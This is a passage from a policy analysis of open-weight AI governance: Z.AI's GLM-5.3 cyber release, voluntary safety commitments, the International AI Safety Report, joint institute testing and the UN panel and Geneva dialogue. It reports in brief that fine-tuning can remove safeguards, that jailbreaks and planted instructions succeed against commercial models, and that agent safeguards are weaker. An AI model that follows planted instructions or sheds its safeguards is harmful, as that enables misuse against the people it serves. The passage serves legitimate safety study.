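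| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Nobody had independently verified these figures when Z.AI announced them. If they are roughly right, GLM-5.3 had reached the frontier at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. It had also more than doubled its predecessor's scores on the attack tests solely through further training of the same base model. A developer who watches only for new base models could miss such a jump.

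Z.AI's safeguards included systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy. In July, CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's intact safeguards still allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 after release.

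The company argued that publishing would help defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel. A delay can help even if the safeguards later fail, because it gives maintainers time to repair their software before attackers have the same tool. Two weeks is a short time for that, especially for organisations that are slow to install updates.

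OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI, but his concern could be valid whatever his motives. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated. It cites the British and American test of Kimi K3, which did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on a target, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved this in an average of 20. The result offers little reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.AI's tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

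Z.AI published the weights at the end of August, as planned. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), the licence requires some companies that sell access to hosted models to pass a Z.AI security review if their revenue exceeds a set amount. This gives Z.AI some influence over large commercial hosts but none over criminals who ignore the licence. The model card later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. It lists the same cyber scores as the August announcement, which suggests the download contains the abilities Z.AI had meant to reserve for verified users.

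The release partly met the Seoul commitments. Z.AI assessed the model before publishing it and gave access in stages. But the model card includes neither a threshold that would have stopped publication nor the results of the two-week review. Z.AI had also announced an approximate release date before the review was complete, so the delay seems to have been more for preparing the release than for deciding whether to go ahead with it. Meanwhile, Z.AI published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a permissive licence.

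### The Chinese industry pledges

Many of Z.AI's domestic competitors made commitments in China instead. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They pledged to create safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can and cannot do.

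These pledges overlap with the good practices in the Seoul text and extend them to major publishers of open weights that had not signed it. The main difference is that the Chinese signatories did not promise to define an intolerable level of risk or to withhold a model that exceeds it. Their pledges are therefore closer to the third step of the scale, checks before release, than to the fourth.

### Compliance and self-set thresholds

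There were reasons to doubt voluntary promises even before the companies signed in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report from that April on four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley Park to allow testing of their systems before release. According to the report, three had yet to give the British institute that access.

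The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, compared companies' policies with each part of the Seoul pledge soon after the Paris deadline. It concluded in its Seoul Commitment Tracker that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part. This standard is demanding because a company with a detailed but incomplete framework falls short, as does one that published almost nothing. Applying it also requires judgement about the quality of written policies.

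The most systematic scoring covers earlier promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric for eight commitments and applied it to 16 companies' public disclosures. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was only 17%. A company that protects its weights well but keeps its methods secret would score badly, so the low figure is better evidence of poor transparency than of poor security. None of these scores measure compliance with the Seoul text, but they show how unevenly companies can treat the same voluntary promise.

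Critics object that a company that sets its own threshold can set it so high that it never interferes with a product, or move it when a model comes close. Defenders can reply that a published threshold at least gives outsiders something to compare. Meta's two frameworks support that reply, because anyone can see that the company changed "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute", ask why, and judge the next release against the new wording.

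However, companies can be compared only if they publish thresholds and someone reads them. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from the time of the signing, complained that people paid almost no attention to what such documents contained or whether companies followed them. Missing thresholds are a particular problem for open weights. Mistral had published none by mid-2025, and Z.AI released its most capable cyber model without stating one.

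Outsiders can find even a published threshold hard to apply. The Seoul signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. Meta conceded in its first framework that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to measure definitively, in numbers, how much a model helps an attacker. Meta's senior managers made the final assessment, with advice from experts. An outsider could compare Meta's rule with another company's, but would still have to trust Meta's judgement about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

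## The International AI Safety Report and the network of AI institutes

Governments that do not want to rely on a company's judgement of its own model can use two shared sources of evidence. The International AI Safety Report is a review of research on advanced AI by independent experts, and a network of government institutes tests models directly. The report came out of the Bletchley Park summit and the network out of the Seoul summit. Both have covered open-weight models in more detail than any summit declaration.

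### How the report is made

The International AI Safety Report began at Bletchley Park, where world leaders wanted a shared base of evidence for decisions about general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, chairs the report and has final responsibility for its text. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 30 people wrote it, with guidance from over 100 experts. Its reviewers included Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face from industry and the Mozilla Foundation from civil society.

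Governments take part through an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Panel members give technical feedback, but the writers decide what to publish. Because no government has to approve the text, the writers can discuss matters that diplomats leave out. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so governments with opposite policies on open weights can all use its findings, but the findings do not commit any government to a policy.

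### What the experts have concluded about open weights

An interim report came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. That edition discussed the benefits and risks of open weights, but its account of the field was soon out of date. The same month, DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. In August, OpenAI released its first open-weight models since 2019.

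Two shorter updates followed later in 2025. The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) examined safeguards and described those for open-weight models as still immature. It also noted that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This harm was already occurring, while the worst scenarios for frontier models were still forecasts.

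The 2026 edition has a full section on open weights. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from a model that only its developer can use to one whose weights, code and data anyone may use without restriction. They consider open weights critical for people in poorer regions to take part in AI development, because leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. They also caution that outside scrutiny makes it more likely, but not certain, that a model's flaws will be found.

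Some of the risks they describe extend beyond the published model. Attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which are harder to probe because their providers monitor use. Developers who build products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but determined ones can still find copies elsewhere.

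The International AI Safety Report also discusses marginal risk and warns, like the OECD, that small increases can add up. If ten developers release models in turn and each release raises the total risk of misuse by 5%, the risk ends up about 63% higher than at the start. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in a given year, would show the total increase, but someone would have to choose the year.

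Despite its rule against policy recommendations, the International AI Safety Report gives developers one firm piece of advice. To avoid catastrophic harm, they should not release an open-weight model without evaluating its risks. They should use the established tests for closed models and additional tests that account for hostile fine-tuning. This corresponds to the third step of the five-step scale, specified checks before release. Experts agreed on this advice, but no government has signed it.

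The writers are more cautious about the overall balance of benefits and risks. For models not capable enough to be dangerous, they think the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. Tse and colleagues cite this passage in their framework for open-weight models but leave out the condition about dangerous capability. That condition matters a great deal because their framework covers only models near the frontier. Tse and colleagues do add that the benefits alone cannot determine whether a developer should release a model.

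### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists have also tried to agree on what research AI safety still needs. More than 100 experts from eleven countries met in Singapore in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which builds on the International AI Safety Report. A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition that July, with contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and of the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes, all in an individual capacity.

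*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) lists the safety of near-frontier open-weight models among the most critical research priorities and describes managing misuse as a shared international interest. Researchers need better ways to estimate what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning, which few developers test. They also need safeguards that survive such fine-tuning and tools to trace a harmful model back to its origin. Because all of these measures may fail, the agenda also includes defences outside the model, such as repairing software flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

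The contributors do not assume that closed models are always safer. Some models might enable serious misuse if a developer published them, even with safeguards. Others might concentrate a great deal of power if they stayed closed, and some might be dangerous either way.

Treating open weights as a research problem lets people who disagree about release work together. A Chinese company that publishes its weights and an American one that keeps them private can both support better tests without giving anything up. But the Consensus is explicitly not a policy document, and its research questions may take years to answer while developers keep publishing models.

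The agreement between the Consensus and the International AI Safety Report is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be, because the experts behind the two texts overlap. Bengio sits on the Consensus's steering committee, and Casper and Mindermann both worked on the report.

### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

The case for publishing powerful models would be much stronger if developers could build in protections that nobody could train away. One attempt is "unlearning", in which the developer alters a finished model to suppress its knowledge of a dangerous field, such as biological hazards. But in the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effects of such techniques. Casper and Mindermann report that the best current methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning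 (each a small adjustment of the weights) when tested by researchers who did not develop them.

Removing dangerous material before training has worked better. In a study that Casper and Mindermann describe, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning meant to teach it the missing abilities as models protected by techniques applied after training. This is the most encouraging result so far, and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report includes the same tenfold figure.

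The result covers only one field, and researchers do not yet know which other abilities filtering can keep out. Filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Developers also struggle to find every harmful passage in a very large dataset, and they may remove useful knowledge too. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because the coding skill that customers pay for also helps attackers. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, so filtering out that knowledge would have undermined that goal.

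Before release, a developer can also test its own model by fine-tuning it as a hostile user might. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, and reported that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. The 2026 edition calls for this kind of additional test. However, OpenAI set the thresholds and ran the test itself, and someone with better methods or more data might produce a more capable version.

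Closed models have weak safeguards too, so an open release may add less risk than it appears to. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. Developers themselves report that attackers given ten attempts to plant malicious instructions in a model's input succeeded about half the time. But companies have made such attacks take much more work, and they can keep fixing a closed model after release.

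### The network of institutes

Testing bodies from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) built on a statement of intent that leaders adopted at the Seoul summit. China, where several leading open-weight developers are based, is not a member and so has no part in the network's tests.

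In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom coordinates it. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety" from the name. The British government presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. All ten founding members still belonged then, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The new name fits the network's earlier work well, because its joint tests had mostly been about testing methods.

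The first two of those tests used open-weight models, which suit joint testing because each institute can run the same model without depending on its developer. In the autumn of 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) includes the following scores.

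| Institute | School mathematics, correct answers | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics came from technical details, such as how the institutes' software read the model's answers and how much text the model could write while reasoning. The institutes discovered this only by sharing their code and reviewing the transcripts together. They had deliberately given the model different instructions on the reading test, and the American team had put more effort into getting the best performance.

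Neither benchmark measures a dangerous ability, but differences in test procedure would cause the same problem for capability thresholds. If an international rule had set a limit of 80 on the reading test, the same model would have exceeded it in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore. Governments that want a common threshold therefore have to agree on a test procedure as well as a score.

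The second exercise, from February 2025, covered languages and cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language tests. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Korean. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Another AI model judged the answers, and human annotators then checked its judgments.

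Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though they stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against attempts to trick the models. In some languages, the models gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful material anyway. The institutes anonymised the results, so readers can't tell whether Mistral's or Google's model was safer. Most of the figures come from a single run per language. The findings are useful to people who want to adapt an open-weight model for Swahili speakers, but less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because the institutes did not try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

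In July 2025 the network tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI reported that the agents passed about 60 to 70% of the safety tests in the best combinations of model and risk, compared with about 99% in the earlier conversational tests. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but it suggests that safeguards built for conversation work less well when a model can act.

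The United States did not take part in that exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a November study of the institutes' roles in the three tests, found no later published test. The network has since kept working on shared guidance, including at a Seoul meeting that AISI describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Some members have also run tests in pairs. Singapore and South Korea examined whether agents leak data during routine office work, and Britain and the United States assessed Kimi K3.

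### How Britain compared open and closed models

AISI's July 2026 study is the most detailed government comparison of open-weight and closed models' skill at cyberattacks. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model in this field when it was released. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. AISI then looked for closed models with about the same success rate and counted the months between the release dates.

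Of the 70 tasks, 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and only eight required more than ten years of experience. The study therefore has the least data on the most advanced skills, which are likely to worry governments most. AISI had left out 26 newer or otherwise less comparable tasks so that it could compare the results with older ones. When AISI used all 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

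Each model had ten attempts at the 32-step simulated attack, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. This matters for an open-weight model because outsiders might be able to improve its planning with better software around it.

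AISI presents the lag of several months as time for defenders to prepare. Organisations with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards. Governments can also use the study to judge how quickly a closed model's abilities become widely available. The study does not show that a particular open-weight release is harmless or unacceptable, and AISI drew neither conclusion.

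The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 came closer to a check before release. UK AISI and CAISI published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The institutes concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it initial access.

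### What evidence can settle

Officials could use the Kimi K3 results to support opposite decisions. One could argue that publishing Kimi K3 would add little risk because four closed models had already completed the same attack, two of them in six or seven of ten attempts. Another could reply that those models run behind safeguards and that no open-weight model had got nearly as far. Both would have their facts right, but they would disagree about which models to compare Kimi K3 with and, even if they settled that, about how much extra risk is acceptable in return for cheaper and more independent AI.

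Better experiments can reduce the disagreement about added risk. AISI commissioned a randomised trial from the research organisation RAND, which describes it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges, half with AI tools and half without. The difference between the groups' results directly measures how much AI helps people with limited skills. To measure what one new release adds, researchers would have to give the control group the open-weight models that anyone can already download.

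A trial of that kind could show that a release makes a certain attack, say, 10% more likely to succeed, but not whether that increase is too much. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks lack clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk. A year later, Tse and colleagues observed that nobody had yet set out thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

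Scientists could help with part of this work, for example by estimating how much damage different limits would allow, but the choice between limits depends on what a country stands to gain and lose. A government whose hospitals run on old software has reason to fear giving attackers another capable tool. Another government may accept the same tool because its universities and companies cannot afford closed models. India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 edition that "responsible openness" of AI models was essential for his country and the Global South. He did not define the term, and the experts' rules left that task to governments.

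## The United Nations panel and dialogue

Every government has a seat at the United Nations, including the many that have no AI company or testing institute of their own. UN members took a position on open models in September 2024, five months before any summit declaration mentioned them.

### The General Assembly's texts

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States proposed the first, in March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China proposed the second, in July, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The UN has continued to treat safety and capacity building as separate themes, and has discussed open models under capacity building.

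In September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. The Compact counts open AI models, open-source software and open data as "digital public goods" because societies can adapt them to their own needs. To qualify, these goods should respect privacy and applicable law, and do no harm.

The condition is part of a definition, so it does not regulate release. A government that considers a model harmful can deny that it is a public good, but the Compact does not require developers to check for harm before publishing, and it assigns nobody to judge whether a model is harmful. General-purpose models are also hard to classify this way, because the same model can translate a health leaflet and write a fraudulent email. The Compact reaches the first step of the five-step scale and only implies the second.

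The Compact also promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set up both through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel's 40 members review the evidence on AI. The dialogue is a yearly meeting open to all member states. Its assigned subjects include "the development of open-source software, open data and open artificial intelligence models", according to a United Nations session programme. This wording repeats the Compact's list but leaves out its condition about harm.

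Both bodies are limited to non-military matters. This excludes one of the sharpest disputes about open weights, the allegation that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models.

### Who wrote the panel's report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the first dialogue. The panel's members come from 37 countries and include two experts from the United States and two from China. Few shared sources of evidence involve both countries. China is not part of the network of testing institutes, and the United States is not among the countries that nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report.

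The two co-chairs have different histories with open models. Yoshua Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which advises developers to evaluate an open-weight model's risks before releasing it. Maria Ressa, a journalist, signed Mozilla's 2023 statement defending openness.

According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Ressa told reporters at the launch that the panel's members, appointed in February, wrote the report in about a month and a half and used figures that run to May. They therefore finished before the summer's strongest open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came out.

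### Four kinds of model compared

The panel's most useful contribution on open weights is a table that compares four ways of developing and releasing a model by how much control each gives third parties and how far the developer can still limit misuse.

| | Proprietary | Open-weight | Open-source | Open development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is open | Nothing substantial | The final weights | The weights and some of what is needed to reproduce them, such as training data | The entire process of development |
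| Control that outsiders gain | None | Moderate | Moderate to high | Full |
| How far the developer can limit misuse | Further than with any other kind, but not far enough | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |

Third parties gain control gradually as a model becomes more open, but the developer loses nearly all its ability to limit misuse at once when it publishes the weights. If so, a company that has already published them gives up little more by releasing its training data, while outsiders understand the model better and gain more power over it. The panel warns that people can then retrain the model for malicious purposes as well as fine-tune it. Even so, a government that values openness for the control it gives has reason to ask developers for more than weights.

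In its entry for proprietary models, the panel judges that even the best-placed developers cannot prevent enough misuse. Releasing a model's weights therefore replaces weak protection with almost none. How much risk this adds depends on how weak the protection of closed models is, which the panel does not try to measure.

The table is also coarse. Its last row describes the developer's position after release, but before release a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, and that protection stays in the downloaded copy. The table doesn't cover staged releases like Z.AI's, in which a model is closed at first and opened a few weeks later. Nor does it separate models by capability, so a small translation model and a model that can break into a company's network fall into the same column.

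### The sovereignty advantage and the safety gap

The panel argues that rich and poor countries differ in their influence over AI as well as their access to it. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of these models, so those companies mostly decide who gets access. A country that depends on foreign models may be able to use AI but have no say over its standards or safeguards.

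Open weights are one of the remedies the panel considers. Local developers can fine-tune a downloaded model for their own region. The panel also sees a "sovereignty advantage" because sensitive data can stay in the country and the model's producer cannot revoke access.

Part of that advantage depends on computers that many countries lack. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. A ministry that has to run its downloaded model on rented foreign servers still sends its data abroad, and the owner of the servers can cut off its access.

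In the same paragraph, the panel gives the drawback that developers cannot monitor open weights or stop people from training away their safeguards. It calls the result a "safety and security gap" between open and closed models, and considers the gap important to address as open-weight models reach capabilities that could threaten national infrastructure. The stated purpose of addressing it is to keep the benefits of open weights, and the panel does not suggest that developers withhold them.

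Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published, so a ministry that relies on it will not lose access, but criminals can also keep using it. A government cannot ask for irrevocable access and also expect the developer to recall a model that proves dangerous, which means any safety check has to come before publication.

The panel described dangerous open-weight models as a future problem, but one of its examples was soon out of date. The report's box on cyber capabilities cites the CyberGym test, on which the best preview models of 2026 succeeded in 83.1% of tasks, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Developers had restricted access to those models because of their cyber skills. Within two months of the report, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which scored about the same according to its developer, Z.AI, though it was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks.

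The panel also links open models to harms that do not require a frontier model, and which a capability threshold for frontier models would therefore not address. Small open-source models can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as frontier ones, which lets almost anyone run a large-scale influence campaign. Offenders can fine-tune open models on child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, though the panel does not say how many came from open models.

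Open weights make a model easier for outsiders to test but harder to monitor in use. Some promising tests, such as those that try to detect from a model's internal activity whether it is being honest, require access to the weights. Outsiders can run these tests on an open-weight model without permission, but they need the developer's cooperation to run them on a closed one. After release, the developer of a closed model can study how people use it and share the patterns, but nobody can observe use as fully when people run a model on their own machines.

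### The panel's box on open-source AI

The panel devotes a page of its report to open-source AI, which it calls a "critical pillar" of modern technology. It says open models spread the enormous cost of training across many users and let outsiders audit the models. It gives examples from poorer countries, where developers have adapted open-weight models to predict crop yields and read medical images at the point of care. It also argues that sharing models reduces AI's total environmental impact, presumably because fewer developers have to train their own.

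The page's short history begins with BLOOM, which the BigScience research consortium released in 2022, and continues through Meta's Llama to China's Qwen and DeepSeek. The panel then lists open models from France, the United Arab Emirates and Russia, and projects in India, Japan and South Korea. Far more countries therefore have a stake in openness than have a company at the frontier. The panel classes open-weight models as open source here, although its own table separates the two.

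On control, the panel repeats that nobody can retract a released model and cites the risk that people will use capable open models to generate sophisticated malware. It adds that researchers "consistently advocate" rigorous safety evaluation before a model is published, and that local communities need help to adapt and assess models safely. It sees a critical role for bodies such as the UN in coordinating global standards, so that "harmonized safety benchmarks" balance the drive for open innovation.

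This is as close as the panel comes to a common rule on release. The page describes benefits and risks, so it reaches the second step of the scale. It approaches the third, but the panel only reports that researchers want evaluation before release and does not specify a test. The International AI Safety Report is more precise, since it calls for tests that account for hostile fine-tuning. Common benchmarks would also require a common procedure, as three governments' institutes found when they got different scores for the same Llama model.

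The two reports are not independent. Bengio leads both, and the panel cites the International AI Safety Report as a source for its warning about malicious use of open models. The UN report therefore adds little new evidence on open weights, and its main value is the range of people who accepted its conclusions.

### Whose view it is

The report does not represent the views of the United Nations or any government. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and affirm that they broadly agree with the findings, but they need not endorse every point. Chinese or American officials can ignore the passage on the safety gap or quote it without being committed to it.

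Ressa described the findings as the minimum on which all the members agreed, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. Requiring agreement tends to remove strong statements in either direction, which may be why the panel neither asks for limits on open release nor says that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. It also makes the remaining findings harder to dismiss. Members of a varied group all accepted that a safety gap exists, and the interest that companies selling closed models have in warning about open ones cannot explain their agreement.

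At the launch, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before their public release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role, and later added that doing so would politicise its work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it avoided recommendations, and that prescriptions would come the following week, when the panel handed the report to governments in Geneva.

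### The Geneva dialogue, July 2026

The dialogue was not designed to prescribe anything either. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the dialogue produces no binding decisions. The co-chairs write a summary, but governments do not negotiate its text, which reduces its political weight. Unlike a summit declaration, which shows what wording governments were willing to sign, the Geneva summary shows how two ambassadors, from El Salvador and Estonia, understood the discussion.

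More than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

The organisers grouped the dialogue's subjects into four clusters. The second, on bridging AI divides, covered open-source AI, capacity-building and access to applications. The third covered safe, secure and trustworthy AI and ways to make national rules compatible. The organisers thus treated open models as a way to help countries that lack AI, and left safety to another session. Delegates could raise misuse in the second cluster or open weights in the third, but nobody had the task of connecting the two subjects.

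The co-chairs identified four areas of emerging convergence, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills call for investment, cooperation and access to technology.
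3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a place where all can meet.

None of the four points on which the co-chairs saw agreement forming mentions open models, fine-tuning or checks before release. The second comes closest, because "access to relevant technologies and resources" could include downloadable weights, though it could also mean discounted access to a closed service. A few days earlier the panel had given governments a comparison of release options, a warning about a safety gap and a possible role for the UN in setting standards, but none of these is among the four points.

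UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety as one of four priorities, along with red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. Speakers in the safety session called for safeguards throughout a system's life and not only during training, according to *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an account by ITU, the UN agency that coordinated the preparations. This is difficult to apply to open weights because the developer loses control of the model once the weights are released. The companies that host the model and the organisations that use it would then have to maintain the safeguards, and a criminal would not do so. ITU's account of the four sessions does not mention open models.

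Participants raised openness and oversight together at least once. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's (2026) notes on the second day, some wanted open-source innovation and "shared oversight mechanisms" to support public trust in AI, but they did not specify what the oversight should check.

In the transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a panellist who works with AI companies suggested standardising evaluation worldwide but fitting deployment rules to the risks of each country and industry. She was speaking about AI in general, but this approach would suit open weights well. Every country receives the same file, so one set of tests could serve them all, but a bank and a village clinic would use the model under very different conditions and may need different rules.

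### Access and misuse

Developing countries had full standing to shape the outcome in Geneva, IT-Online reported. Until then, the countries that build AI had largely written the rules for it, according to *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*, a report from the trade news site Compare the Cloud. CADE reports that the co-chairs' summary records calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. Open weights can serve part of that aim, but they don't provide computing power.

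Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) observes that governments without a large AI company must in practice often choose between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese models. A government that adopts an open-weight model must find its own way to manage the risks, but it could still see conditions on releasing weights as richer countries taking that option away.

Governments that stress misuse can reply that a published model also reaches people who will attack hospitals and banks, and that these attackers may be anywhere. The panel's findings strengthen this reply. The panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because many countries there have fewer means to prevent or recover from it. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. The panel gives the example of an East African scam,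 using mobile money and local languages, that safeguards designed elsewhere may miss. The countries with the most to gain from open weights may therefore also be among those most exposed to their misuse.

Both sides could support better local testing. Urvashi Aneja, who directs the Digital Futures Lab in India, told the Geneva meeting that the lack of oversight capacity was one of the least-discussed AI divides. The panel suggests national and regional safety institutes. A country with such an institute could test a downloaded model in its own languages before a ministry adopted it, and judge for itself whether a new release increased the danger. Local testing would not stop anyone from publishing a model, so the countries where the developers are based would not have to do anything.

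The main proposal to come out of Geneva is a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which Chatham House, a London think tank, describes as connecting existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested a minimum for 2027: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and evaluation in several languages. Shared terms would help with open weights, since official texts still use "open source" for several different things. Consistent documentation would let a buyer see whether a developer had tested a fine-tuned copy.

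Chatham House says the arrangement could not bind the United States or China, whose companies make the leading open-weight models. The arrangement could still influence how models are used after publication. A government that cannot stop a foreign company from releasing a model can decide which models its hospitals and ministries may use. If many governments used the same criteria, developers who want those institutions as users would have a reason to meet them. Shared criteria would work better against careless releases of flawed models than against deliberate misuse, because they would not affect criminals.

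### The next dialogue, May 2027

The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, about seven weeks before the Geneva AI summit. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to lead it. South Korea has some experience of the subject because it co-hosted the summit that produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and joined the network of testing institutes.

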